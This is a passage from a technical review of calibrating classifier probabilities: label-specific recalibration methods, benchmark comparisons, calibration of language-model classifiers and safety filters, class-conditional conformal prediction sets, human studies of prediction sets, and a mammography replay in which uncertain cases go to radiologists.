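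Another approach keeps temperature scaling but uses several temperatures. Frenkel and Goldberger (2021), in *Network Calibration by Class-based Temperature Scaling*, found that calibration error differs between labels and fitted a temperature for each one. Panchenko and colleagues extend the idea to any type of correction. They group the calibration cases by predicted label, fit a correction to each group, and then apply the correction for the predicted label to each new case. In the example, a temperature of 0.63 for images labelled A raises their confidence to 90%, and a temperature of 1.64 for images labelled B lowers theirs to 70%. Every image keeps its label because dividing all of its scores by the same number does not change which is highest.

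Vector scaling gives each label's raw score its own multiplier and shift. Matrix scaling computes each label's new score from the old scores of all the labels, so it can correct for pairs that the classifier tends to confuse. Dirichlet calibration, Kull and colleagues' method, does the same with the logarithms of the probabilities, so it works for any classifier that outputs probabilities, including those without raw scores. On photographs of house numbers, their fitted correction raised the probability of one digit whenever the probability of another was high, which removed 26 confusions between the two.

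The number of values to fit grows quickly:

| Method | Values to fit for k labels | For 100 labels | Can it change the predicted label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | No |
| Temperature for each predicted label | k | 100 | No |
| One-versus-rest Platt scaling | 2k | 200 | Yes |
| One-versus-rest histogram, 10 bins | 10k | 1,000 | Yes |
| One-versus-rest isotonic regression | depends on the data | depends on the data | Yes |
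| Vector scaling | 2k | 200 | Yes |
| Matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration | k(k + 1) | 10,100 | Yes |

A correction with thousands of values can overfit a small calibration set, matching its chance patterns and then doing badly on new cases. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this with penalties. Their method starts from one multiplier shared by all labels. It then allows each label its own shift, an adjustment to the multiplier, and weights for the other labels' scores, but adds a penalty to the log loss for each of these.

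With k labels and n calibration cases, the penalty has a coefficient of k/n for the adjustments and shifts, and k(k − 1)/n for the weights between labels. For 10 labels and 1,000 cases, the coefficients are 0.01 and 0.09. For 100 labels and 5,000 cases, they are 0.02 and 1.98, so the method uses the weights between labels only if they improve the fit a lot. When data are scarce, the method becomes more like temperature scaling.

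Keeping the predicted label unchanged during recalibration matters less when a system applies cost-based thresholds to the probabilities, because the system may not choose the most likely label anyway.

### Results up to 2024

Kull and colleagues first tested classifiers other than deep networks, such as decision trees and naive Bayes. They trained 11 types of classifier on 21 small datasets and ranked seven options, including no correction, by how often the resulting probabilities passed a statistical test of classwise calibration. Dirichlet calibration had the best average rank, 2.3, but passed only a little over 60% of the tests. One-versus-rest isotonic regression had an average rank of 3.3, temperature scaling 4.4 and no correction 5.0.

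Their experiments on image networks show that the problem in the opening example occurs in practice. One network classified photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten categories such as cats and trucks. After temperature scaling, it passed a test of confidence calibration at the 1% significance level. But it clearly failed the classwise test, because its probabilities were too high for one label and too low for another.

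The table gives the classwise error for this network, a wide ResNet, and five others. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories, and SVHN contains the house numbers. The figures must be sums over the labels, because an average over 100 labels cannot exceed 0.02.

| Network and dataset | No correction | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
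| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.198 | 0.171 | 0.057 | 0.059 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.420 | 0.186 | 0.171 | 0.180 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.473 | 0.385 | 0.203 | 0.213 |
| Small convolutional network, SVHN | 0.159 | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| ResNet 152, SVHN | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.020 |

For the wide ResNet, a single temperature removed at least about half the calibration error, and correcting each label separately removed some of the rest. For LeNet, a small network of a much older design, a single temperature hardly helped on CIFAR-10, while the label-specific methods removed about 70% of the error. The last network was already well calibrated, and the label-specific methods made its calibration slightly worse.

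Panchenko and colleagues suggest that a single temperature works well because of neural collapse, the tendency of deep networks late in training to space their labels at equal distances from one another. Further training then inflates the scores of all the labels together, and one temperature can undo that. If this is right, label-specific correction should matter most for networks that have not reached this equal spacing, and LeNet may be one of them.

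Panchenko and colleagues also ran one of the few tests designed around imbalanced data. They generated two artificial datasets with five labels each, one balanced and one in which the commonest label made up about 30% of cases and the rarest about 10%. On each they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They then compared four types of correction in their ordinary form and in a form fitted separately to each predicted label. The figures show how much the separate fitting changed the classwise error:

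| Type of correction | Balanced data | Imbalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | +0.4% | −9% |
| Beta calibration (a relative of Platt scaling) | −31% | −22% |
| Isotonic regression | −12% | −14% |
| Histogram binning | −10% | −15% |

Panchenko and colleagues conclude that separate fitting is especially useful for imbalanced data. The results for three of the four corrections support this, but beta calibration gained more from separate fitting on the balanced data. The imbalance was also mild compared with that in a screening clinic, where one patient in a hundred might have the disease.

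The same experiment shows that the usual calibration error can mislead. When Panchenko and colleagues fitted beta calibration to the top answer alone, ignoring which label it was, that error fell by 40% on the imbalanced data while the classwise error rose by 29%.

Panchenko and colleagues tested the four corrections on real data, using classifiers of scanned documents, film reviews, possibly malicious computer files and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Separate fitting reduced the classwise error in seven of the 16 combinations, increased it in seven (by less than 1% in four of them) and made no difference in two. Temperature scaling produced both the largest improvement, 33% on the malware classifier, and the largest deterioration, 15% on the film reviews. Frenkel and Goldberger had reported better results for their label-specific temperatures, with state-of-the-art calibration on a variety of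 image datasets and almost no loss of accuracy.

By 2024 some researchers had abandoned separate corrections for classifiers with many labels. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) points out that ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, provides only 25 examples of each label in a calibration set of 25,000. One-versus-rest correction must therefore learn each label's correction from 25 positive examples and 24,975 negative ones. The paper proposes fitting a single correction for all labels to the top answer's confidence, based on whether that answer is correct. This improved the standard methods on many image and text classifiers, but it would leave both labels in the opening example at 80%.

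### What the 2025 and 2026 comparisons changed

The older results disagreed partly because each paper used its own small selection of datasets. Berta and colleagues tested structured matrix scaling more broadly, running about 1,400 experiments across 68 tabular datasets and seven types of classifier. Matrix scaling without penalties increased the log loss on almost half the datasets. With the new penalties, it beat both vector and temperature scaling.

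They also reused Kull and colleagues' image networks. On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling without penalties raised one network's log loss from about 2 to about 31. Structured matrix scaling reduced it by 0.970, and temperature scaling, which fits a single number, reduced it by 0.961, or 99% as much. LeNet was again the exception, with structured matrix scaling reducing its log loss by 0.273 and temperature scaling by 0.134.

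Dirichlet calibration did badly in this comparison, partly because Berta and colleagues used a fixed penalty to save computing time. The method's inventors recommend choosing the penalty separately for each dataset. With the fixed penalty, the method raised the CIFAR-100 network's log loss by 1.08. In Kull and colleagues' own test, with the penalty chosen for the dataset, it lowered the same network's log loss by 0.96, about as much as temperature scaling did.

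*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, with nearly 2,000 experiments. Its main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and what happened. The score penalises both poor calibration and any loss of the classifier's ability to tell cases apart. The table shows the average improvement for tasks with more than two labels, multiplied by 100. Negative numbers mean the correction made the probabilities worse.

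| Method | Older tabular models | Recent tabular models | Image networks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.41 | −0.02 | 4.09 | 0.32 |
| One-versus-rest Platt scaling | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4.52 | 0.11 |
| One-versus-rest isotonic regression | 0.45 | −0.06 | 4.16 | −1.46 |
| One-versus-rest histogram, equal-sized bins | −4.39 | −1.81 | −5.10 | −65.06 |
| Vector scaling | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4.83 | 0.00 |
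| Structured vector scaling | 0.52 | 0.02 | 4.80 | 0.33 |
| Dirichlet calibration, fixed penalty | 0.36 | −0.01 | 0.06 | not tested |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | −0.04 | −0.06 | −10.12 | not tested |
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.63 | 0.02 | 5.17 | not tested |

Structured matrix scaling was the best method overall. On image networks, it beat about 95% of the other methods in an average experiment and raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, so it corrected more labels than it made wrong. Its advantage over a single temperature was still modest. For recent tabular models, no correction made a meaningful difference. On ImageNet, matrix methods would need about a million values, and structured vector scaling was hardly better than a single temperature.

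Histogram binning lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 74 percentage points because it gave many labels a similar probability for the same image. With ten equal-sized bins, the top bin for each label holds a tenth of all images, but only one image in a thousand has the label. Even if all of those images are in the top bin, the corrected probability there is only 1%. An average image is in the top bin for about 100 labels, so the choice between them becomes almost arbitrary.

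The choice of measure can hide such damage. In 832 experiments on tabular data with two labels, histogram binning with equal-sized bins reduced the ordinary calibration error more than any other method but had the worst Brier score. Older papers that ranked methods by this binned error alone may therefore have favoured methods that work by binning.

For tasks with two labels, such as "benign" and "malignant", Platt scaling was among the best methods in *CalArena*. On image networks it improved the Brier score by 3.4 points, compared with 2.8 for temperature scaling. Platt scaling has only one more parameter than temperature scaling, a shift that raises one label's probability and lowers the other's.

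*CalArena* does not settle some of the older claims. Berta and colleagues did not test separate temperatures for each predicted label, so nobody has compared that method with the newer ones at this scale. They also did not report classwise error. The Brier score rewards getting each label right, but it averages over cases, so a large error on a rare label hardly affects it.

Researchers also disagree about what a correction should minimise. Huang and colleagues argue that fitting with log loss or the Brier score makes overfitting more likely, and propose a different objective that leaves accuracy unchanged. It had the lowest average calibration error in their own tests. The best methods in *CalArena* minimise log loss, with penalties against overfitting, but that benchmark did not include Huang and colleagues' method.

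### Language models as classifiers

A language model can classify text without being trained for the task. The prompt lists the possible labels, and the system takes the model's probability of answering with each label word, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. The results depend partly on the words chosen as labels. A model may favour "toxic" over "clean" regardless of the comment, which is known as label bias.

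The standard remedy is contextual calibration. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a study of language models that diagnose computer faults, traces the method to Zhao and colleagues. The system first gives the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. It then divides each label's probability on a real input by its probability on the empty input, and rescales the results.

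Suppose the empty input gets 70% for "toxic" and 30% for "clean", and a real comment gets 60% and 40%. Dividing the comment's scores by the empty input's scores gives 0.86 and 1.33. Rescaled to total 100%, these become 39% and 61%, so the comment's label changes from "toxic" to "clean". Saerens and colleagues' correction for base rates uses the same arithmetic.

Batch calibration, from Zhou and colleagues, replaces the empty input with the average over a batch of real inputs. It needs no labelled examples, but it can go wrong if some labels really are more common than others. If 95% of the comments in a batch are clean, the average will lean heavily towards "clean", and the correction will remove that real difference along with the bias.

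Label length causes a further bias. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and a label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so labels with more tokens tend to get lower probabilities. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts each label's probability for its length before dividing by the probability for the empty input.

Recent tests suggest that these corrections often fall short. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) examined cases in which models had collapsed onto one label of a pair. Contextual calibration repaired 10 of 19 cases in two ordinary language models and 6 of 26 in three diffusion language models, which fill in the words of a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. A second standard correction repaired only 4 of the 45 cases. *RBCorr* (2026) instead estimates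 the bias from 100 examples. It raised accuracy only a little on individual datasets and helped smaller models most.

Removing label bias is also not enough to make the confidence accurate. Dividing each label's probability by a fixed probability for that label has the same effect as adding a fixed shift to its score. This is vector scaling without the multipliers, so it can move probability from one label to another but cannot correct general overconfidence.

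Safety filters are language models that check users' requests to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers, and block anything they classify as unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of these filters on 12 datasets. The filters gave most outputs a confidence above 90%, but those outputs were wrong far more often than that implies. The average calibration error for users' requests ranged from 14% for the best filter to 29% for the worst. Under jailbreak attacks, which disguise harmful requests, the best filter still classified requests well, but its calibration error was 35%.

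Contextual calibration worked well for requests, where it has the advantage of needing no labelled examples. Temperature scaling worked better for the chatbot's answers.

These filters usually decide first whether a text is safe and then, if it is not, which category of harm it belongs to. Liu and colleagues tested only the first decision, because filters use different lists of categories. Their results therefore don't show whether, for example, "violence" needs a higher threshold than "fraud". They do suggest that calibration may differ between "safe" and "unsafe". The calibration error of Llama-Guard, one of the older filters, was 9% on one general moderation dataset and 68% on a set of harmful requests. A filter that labels many harmful requests "safe" with high confidence would produce this pattern. The filters date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current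 ones.

### Rare labels and changing data

A label-specific correction is unreliable if it is based on too few examples. If a calibration set contains 20 outputs with a rare label and 18 of them are right, the best estimate of the label's accuracy is 90%, but the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Checking a high confidence threshold takes even more data. Suppose a hospital wants to clear patients automatically only if their risk of disease is below 1%. If it follows up 300 cleared patients and finds no disease in any of them, the true risk could still be as high as 1%.

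The same shortage affects the benchmarks. Panchenko and colleagues note that splitting the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 into five parts leaves only about 200 images per label in each part. Most have probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the bins in between are nearly empty and the classwise error fluctuates by chance. This may explain some of the contradictory results on real data. It also means a developer with a rare label often can't tell whether a correction has worked.

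A correction may also become unreliable if the data change after deployment. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-Guard's calibration error depended heavily on which chatbot had written the answers it was checking. The error was 10.5% for Llama 2's answers and 49.4% for Solar's. An operator who had fitted a correction on Llama 2's answers would have had little reason to trust it on Solar's.

A label-specific correction can make confidence figures less accurate if the base rates change. In the opening example, 60% of the images belong to A, and the correction raises the confidence of A labels to 90% and lowers that of B labels to 70%. Suppose that A later makes up only 20% of the images, while the images of each category look the same as before. The A labels are now right only 60% of the time, and the B labels 93% of the time. The original 80% confidence is off by 20 points for A labels and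 13 for B labels, while the corrected figures are off by 30 and 23.

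## Prediction sets with an error limit for each label

Recalibration is meant to make every probability accurate, which takes more examples than a rare label usually has. Conformal prediction has the more modest goal of producing a prediction set, a list of labels built to contain the true one at a rate the designer chooses, such as 90%. It derives this set from the classifier's probabilities without changing them.

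### From scores to sets

As with recalibration, the designer needs a trained classifier and a calibration set. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure.

1. Score each calibration example by how badly its true label fits. The simplest score is 1 minus the classifier's probability for the true label, so a probability of 70% gives a score of 0.30.
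2. Sort the scores and pick a cut-off. For n examples and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
3. For a new case, score every possible label in the same way and output all the labels that score at or below the cut-off.

With 99 examples, the position is 0.9 × 100, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If a new case comes from the same source as the examples, the score of its unknown true label is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among the 99 example scores. In 90 of those positions, the score is within the cut-off and the set includes the true label. The coverage, which is the share of sets that contain the true label, is therefore at least 90%. This holds even for a bad classifier, although its sets are longer.

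The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration examples, so a new scanner could break it. It also holds only on average over the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. With any one set of 99 examples, the true coverage will usually be between 84% and 95%.

The guarantee also does not apply to each set separately. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes a system that outputs diseases B and D at a 95% confidence level, and interprets this as a 95% probability that the patient has one of the two. That probability holds on average over all patients, but the sets may be right less often for difficult patients and more often for easy ones.

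### A separate cut-off for each label

Overall coverage of 90% does not guarantee any minimum coverage for a rare label. If 5% of a hospital's patients are ill, a system can reach 90% by listing "clear" for 95% of the healthy ones, even if it never lists "disease" for anyone. When Ding and colleagues applied the standard procedure to ImageNet, overall coverage was 89.8%, almost exactly the target, but the sets contained "flamingo" for 99.2% of the flamingos and "water jug" for only 50.8% of the water jugs.

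The remedy is to run the procedure once for each label, using only the calibration examples that have that label. This guarantees class-conditional coverage, meaning that for each label, at least 90% of the cases that truly have it get a set that contains it.

Suppose the hospital's calibration set has 99 healthy and 99 ill patients. The 90th smallest score is 0.30 for the healthy patients and 0.96 for the ill ones. A prediction set then includes "clear" if its probability is at least 70%, and "disease" if its probability is at least 4%.

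| Probability of disease | Does "clear" pass? | Does "disease" pass? | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Yes | No | Clear |
| 10% | Yes | Yes | Clear, disease |
| 50% | No | Yes | Disease |

Patients with scores between 4% and 30% get both labels, so this range serves as a review band. To set it, the hospital only has to decide how often each true label may be left out of the prediction set. It can choose a different limit for each label, and might accept 10% for "clear" but only 1% for "disease". It doesn't have to put a figure on the harm of an error, as it does with the cost formulas.

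Stricter error limits require more examples of each label. With nine examples of a label and a 90% target, the cut-off is the ninth smallest score, which is the largest. With eight, the formula gives position 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there are only eight scores, so the procedure has to include the label in every set. For a 1% error limit, this happens with fewer than 99 examples. The result is still unreliable just above the minimum. With ten examples and a 90% target, there is an 11% chance that the label's true coverage is below 80%.

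Label-specific cut-offs can keep their coverage when base rates change, whereas label-specific confidence corrections can go wrong. Each cut-off depends only on examples of its own label, so if the disease becomes rarer, the coverage of each label stays the same as long as the ill and the healthy patients look the same as before.

However, prediction sets with high coverage can still have low predictive value. With 90% coverage, about 10% of the healthy patients get a set that contains only "disease". If one patient in a hundred is ill, such a set is right no more than about 8% of the time, like the "malignant" outputs in the tumour example. A user who treats a single-label set as certain would be badly misled.

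### Many labels and rare labels

A separate cut-off for each label works well with two labels and plenty of examples. With hundreds of labels, many have too few examples, and the sets become very large. Ding and colleagues let similar labels share a cut-off. They summarise each label's calibration scores by a few percentiles, group the labels whose percentiles are alike, and compute one cut-off per group from fresh examples. Labels too rare to be grouped get the overall cut-off.

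The table shows the results on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs that Ding and colleagues sorted into 663 families, some much more common than others. The first figure in each cell is the average distance between a label's coverage and 90%, in percentage points. The second is the average number of labels in a set.

| Dataset and calibration examples per label | One shared cut-off | A cut-off for each label | A cut-off for each group |
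|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 7.7 / 354 | 4.9 / 2.5 |
| ImageNet, 20 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 5.4 / 23 | 3.9 / 2.7 |
| ImageNet, 75 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 2.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.7 |
| iNaturalist, 20 on average | 7.0 / 3.1 | 7.8 / 364 | 6.4 / 3.4 |
| iNaturalist, 75 on average | 7.0 / 3.2 | 4.8 / 55 | 5.3 / 3.8 |

Grouping gets most of the benefit of separate cut-offs while adding less than one label per set. But the improvement is modest when examples are scarce, and the guarantee applies to each group as a whole, so a label that differs from the rest of its group can still exceed the error limit. Ding and colleagues advise using the shared cut-off when most labels have fewer than about ten examples, and separate cut-offs when even the rarest label has about 100. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) also tested grouping by a known hierarchy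 of labels. It favours grouping by scores for conformal prediction, but finds the hierarchy more informative about the underlying process.

The measure in the table, which *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) also uses, counts both too much and too little coverage as errors. Flamingo's 99.2% coverage adds nine points to the total. This is partly why separate cut-offs score so badly with ten examples per label, when the sets contain a third of all the labels. For a hospital worried about missed diseases, a count of the labels with far too little coverage would be more useful.

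*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) reports such a count for photographs of 1,081 plant species, a few very common and most rare. All the methods in the table had a target of 90% overall coverage.

| Method | Average labels per set | Species with coverage of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|
| One shared cut-off | 1.57 | 421 |
| A cut-off for each species | 780 | 0 |
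| Shared cut-off, adjusted for how common each species is | 2.57 | 180 |

The adjustment in the last row divides the probability of each species by its share of the training photographs. If a photograph has a 60% probability of showing a species that makes up 6% of the data, the result is 10. A 2% probability of a species that makes up 0.01% gives 200, so the rare species enters the set first. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon prove that if the probabilities are exact, no other rule achieves higher average coverage across species with sets of the same average size. The adjustment is worth the one extra label per set, because it more than halves the number of species that the sets miss at least half the time. But 180 such species remain, and the method guarantees only overall coverage.

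The same paper tests a weighted average of the shared cut-off and the separate ones. Giving the shared cut-off 1% of the weight reduced the average set from 780 species to 7.6. The guaranteed overall coverage fell to 80%, but actual coverage stayed close to 90%.

A designer who wants more caution about particular labels can also give them extra weight. When Ding, Fermanian and Salmon gave extra weight to the 33 at-risk species in the data, the prediction sets included those species more often. The sets grew slightly, and coverage of the other species did not noticeably change.

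### What people do with prediction sets

A set with one label means that the system found no other plausible answer. A set with several labels flags the output as uncertain and lists the alternatives to check. It doesn't show which is most likely unless the designer adds an order or a score. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no single best way for a person to use such a set, whereas decision theory defines the best use of a calibrated probability.

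*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* describes an early experiment with 120 people, in which prediction sets improved people's performance more than the system's top answer alone. The groups were small, and the experimenters had picked the images by hand. Three larger experiments followed.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and one of three conditions. The tasks were naming objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in Reddit comments, and classifying names in Wikipedia sentences. Participants got no help, a list of the system's three most likely labels, or a conformal set with about the same coverage as the list.

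People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the three-label lists in all three tasks (59.1% versus 55.4% for emotions). Cresswell and colleagues attribute the improvement to the sets being shorter on average (1.7 to 2.5 labels) and varying in length with the system's uncertainty, but the experiment cannot separate these two effects. Sets helped most when they contained a single label, and accuracy on the emotion task fell to 56.9% in a version with slightly longer sets. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from telling people when they could safely accept the answer, and less from making them check doubtful ones.

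Response times don't show extra checking either. People who saw the sets took longer on cases with larger ones, but so did participants who never saw a set, because those cases were hard for everyone. Participants chose an answer from the set 92% to 99% of the time, close to the coverage stated on screen. This match doesn't show that they relied on the sets appropriately, because they may not have rejected the sets that left out the correct answer.

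In two of the three tasks, people who were given prediction sets were less accurate than the system's top answer alone, which was right 67.2% of the time for emotions. In the object task, the system was weak on particular labels (bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones), and its sets tended to make people worse at recognising these objects than people without help.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues got less favourable results in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024). They had 600 people each label 16 ImageNet photographs, choosing from all 1,000 labels. Participants saw either no predictions, the top answer with its confidence, the ten most likely labels with their confidence, or a conformal set with a 95% target. Each person labelled four ordinary photographs and 12 with heavy artificial blur, snow or frost.

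On the ordinary photographs, people were less accurate with sets than with the top answer or the ten-label list. On the corrupted ones, sets gave them an advantage, especially when the sets were small. The photographs Zhang and colleagues selected suggest why:

| Photographs | Top answer correct | True label in the ten-label list | True label in the set | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.5% | 97.5% | 95% | 20 |
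| Corrupted | 52.5% | 70% | 95% | 39 |

For the ordinary photographs, the sets offered little benefit over the ten-label list, which was half as long as the average set, contained the true label slightly more often and included confidence scores. For corrupted photographs, the list omitted the true label 30% of the time, so a longer set was useful. The sets in Cresswell and colleagues' experiment were about a tenth as long, which probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies.

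The high coverage on corrupted photographs was partly luck, since Zhang and colleagues saw coverage of around 80% in other selections. The guarantee doesn't apply to corrupted photographs because the calibration photographs were all clean.

Both experiments let people choose a label outside the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether people should have this option. In their study, 2,751 people made 194,407 predictions about distorted photographs with 16 possible labels. A strict version of the system made people choose from the set, while a lenient version also let them select "Other" and choose from the remaining labels. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier alone 84.8%.

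The strict version led to higher accuracy than the lenient one at every competitive error limit. This is surprising, because a user of the strict version is always wrong when the set omits the true label. The most likely explanation is that people with the lenient version relied too little on the sets. They chose a wrong answer from outside a set that contained the true label more often than they chose the true label when the set omitted it.

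The result is an average over all labels, so it would be risky to apply it to a system with low coverage for some of them. If a strict system used the ImageNet sets with a shared cut-off, nobody could correctly label the 49% of water jugs whose sets omit "water jug", even when the jug is obvious. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies this kind of harm, in which a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. Class-conditional coverage is therefore much more important when users must choose from the set.

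All participants in these three studies were members of the public working online. None of the experiments compared a shared cut-off with label-specific ones, so they show how people use prediction sets but not whether setting an error limit for each label improves decisions.

### Equal coverage for groups of people

The closest evidence comes from an experiment that tested separate cut-offs for groups of people rather than for labels. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked each of 600 participants to recognise either occupations from photographs, occupations from short biographies, or emotions from voice recordings. Some participants had no help. Others saw sets with a shared cut-off, sets with a separate cut-off for each group, or sets from a third method that fixed the average length. The people in the photographs were grouped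 by age band, and those in the biographies and recordings were grouped into women and men.

Separate cut-offs made coverage more equal but the benefit to participants less equal. The table compares groups by how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer. A value of 1 means the sets helped equally with every group, and 1.51 means the improvement in the odds was 51% larger for the group that gained most than for the group that gained least.

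| Task | Shared cut-off | Separate cut-off for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation from photograph | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from biography | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from voice | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Some groups were harder to classify than others. Raising coverage for a harder group required adding labels to its prediction sets, and people do worse with longer sets. In the photograph task, the largest coverage gap between age groups shrank from 11.4 points to 2.6, while the largest gap in average set size grew from 0.75 labels to 3.16. On photographs of older people, participants may have done slightly worse with the longer sets than with no help, though that result was not statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set size instead of coverage.

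They quote Ding and colleagues' remark that class-conditional sets are effectively "fair" to all labels as an example of the assumption they reject. But groups and labels divide the data in different ways. A person's age group is available before the system builds the set, so the system can apply a looser cut-off to that group alone, and only that group gets longer sets. The true label isn't available at that point, so if the designer loosens the cut-off for "water jug", the system adds that label to the sets for vases and bottles as well as jugs. Coverage of jugs improves, but users get longer sets for many other objects.

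Equalising coverage could also help labels much more than age groups, since the age groups differed in coverage by 11 points, while water jugs were 39 points short of the target. People rarely choose an answer outside the set, so if a label is missing from half of its sets, they can recognise it little more than half the time. The finding that long sets reduce accuracy therefore probably carries over to labels, but the finding that equal coverage widens the differences may not.

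In Ding, Fermanian and Salmon's simulations of users, separate cut-offs for each species helped only those who could reliably pick the right plant out of a very long list. With the adjustment for how common each species is, accuracy was more even across species than with the ordinary shared cut-off, and the best-recognised species lost only a little accuracy. Real users may behave differently, and the simulations ignore the effort of reading a long set.

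With only two labels, prediction sets stay short. But if the hospital raises the coverage of "disease" from 90% to 99%, more healthy patients get both labels, and each of those patients needs a review.

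## Replays on stored records: sending uncertain cases to people

Before a clinic lets a classifier decide its easier cases, it can test the idea on its own past cases, provided the records include the outcomes and the doctors' decisions. Researchers run the classifier on all of these cases and let it decide the ones it is sure about. For the rest, they use the decision the doctors made at the time. They then compare the combined result with what the doctors achieved alone.

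Suppose a clinic has 1,000 old cases and the classifier is confident about 400 of them. The doctors got 380 of those 400 right, and the classifier gets 385 right. The doctors got 510 of the other 600 right. Using the classifier's decisions for the 400 and the doctors' recorded decisions for the rest gives 895 correct decisions, compared with 890 for the doctors alone. A replay can show whether a classifier can take over some cases without reducing accuracy, but not whether people would check the doubtful ones more carefully, because it assumes they decide exactly as they did before.

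The largest replays use records from breast cancer screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (double reading). The programmes also record who was recalled for further tests and who later turned out to have cancer.

### The Dutch mammography study

In *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (2025), Verboom, Kroes and colleagues replayed more than 41,000 examinations of about 15,500 women from a screening unit in Utrecht. Two radiologists had read each examination between 2003 and 2018. According to *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, one network finds suspicious regions and a second gives each region a probability of malignancy. The system combines these probabilities into a score from 1 to 100 for the whole examination, and separately computes how uncertain it is.

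The researchers compared eight measures of uncertainty. Some used only the most suspicious region and others used all of them. Some used the probability itself, while others used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off and treats disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. Only three of the eight could reduce the radiologists' work without making the results worse. The best was the entropy of the mean probability, p, for the most suspicious region:

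entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 at a probability of 50%, 0.47 at 10% or 90%, and 0.08 at 1% or 99%. Examinations whose entropy exceeded a threshold went to double reading, whatever their score. Otherwise, the machine alone recalled or cleared the woman by comparing the score with a second threshold.

Verboom and colleagues split the women into two equal groups. They used the first group to choose the pair of thresholds that sent the fewest examinations to radiologists while finding at least as many cancers as double reading and recalling no more women. They then tested those thresholds on the second group.

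In the second group, radiologists would have read 61.9% of the examinations. The recall rate would have been 23.6 per 1,000 examinations instead of 23.9, and the cancer detection rate 6.6 per 1,000 instead of 6.7. The machine would have cleared only one woman whose cancer the radiologists had caught. One radiologist had seen nothing abnormal in her examination, and the other had seen a suspicious finding that proved to be an early cancer.

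The published rates imply that the radiologists had found about 70 cancers among the examinations the machine decided. The machine missed only one of these, which is reassuring, but with so few cancers the true miss rate could be as high as 8%.

If the machine had decided every case, it would have had to recall 52.8 women per 1,000 to find as many cancers as double reading, more than twice as many as the radiologists recalled. The researchers also tried ignoring uncertainty and sending all but the lowest-scoring examinations to radiologists, who then had to read 91.1% of examinations to keep detection and recall at the same level. That comparison probably makes the uncertainty measure look more useful than it is, because the uncertainty-based system could also recall women. A machine that only clears women can't make up for the cancers it misses by finding others that the radiologists missed.

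Those recalls, 19% of the total or about 4.5 per 1,000 examinations, are a problem in themselves because the machine would have made them alone. Ridley's *Are women ready for AI to read their mammograms?* reports that over 75% of the more than 900 Dutch women surveyed disapproved of AI reading mammograms without a radiologist. In the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, Verboom suggests that radiologists could check the machine's recalls too. This would raise their share of the reading only from 61.9% to about 62.3%. But it would not satisfy women who want a radiologist to look at every mammogram, because the machine would still clear about 376 of every 1,000 examinations alone.

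All the examinations came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's equipment. Verboom told AJMC (2025), the website of a US journal on managed care, that the numbers would probably differ in the United States, where only one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

### Separate cut-offs for "normal" and "suspicious"

A limit on entropy sets the same confidence threshold for both labels, since probabilities of 10% and 90% have the same entropy. The cost formulas usually give different thresholds for the two labels. In the hospital example, "clear" needed 99% confidence and "disease" only 80%.

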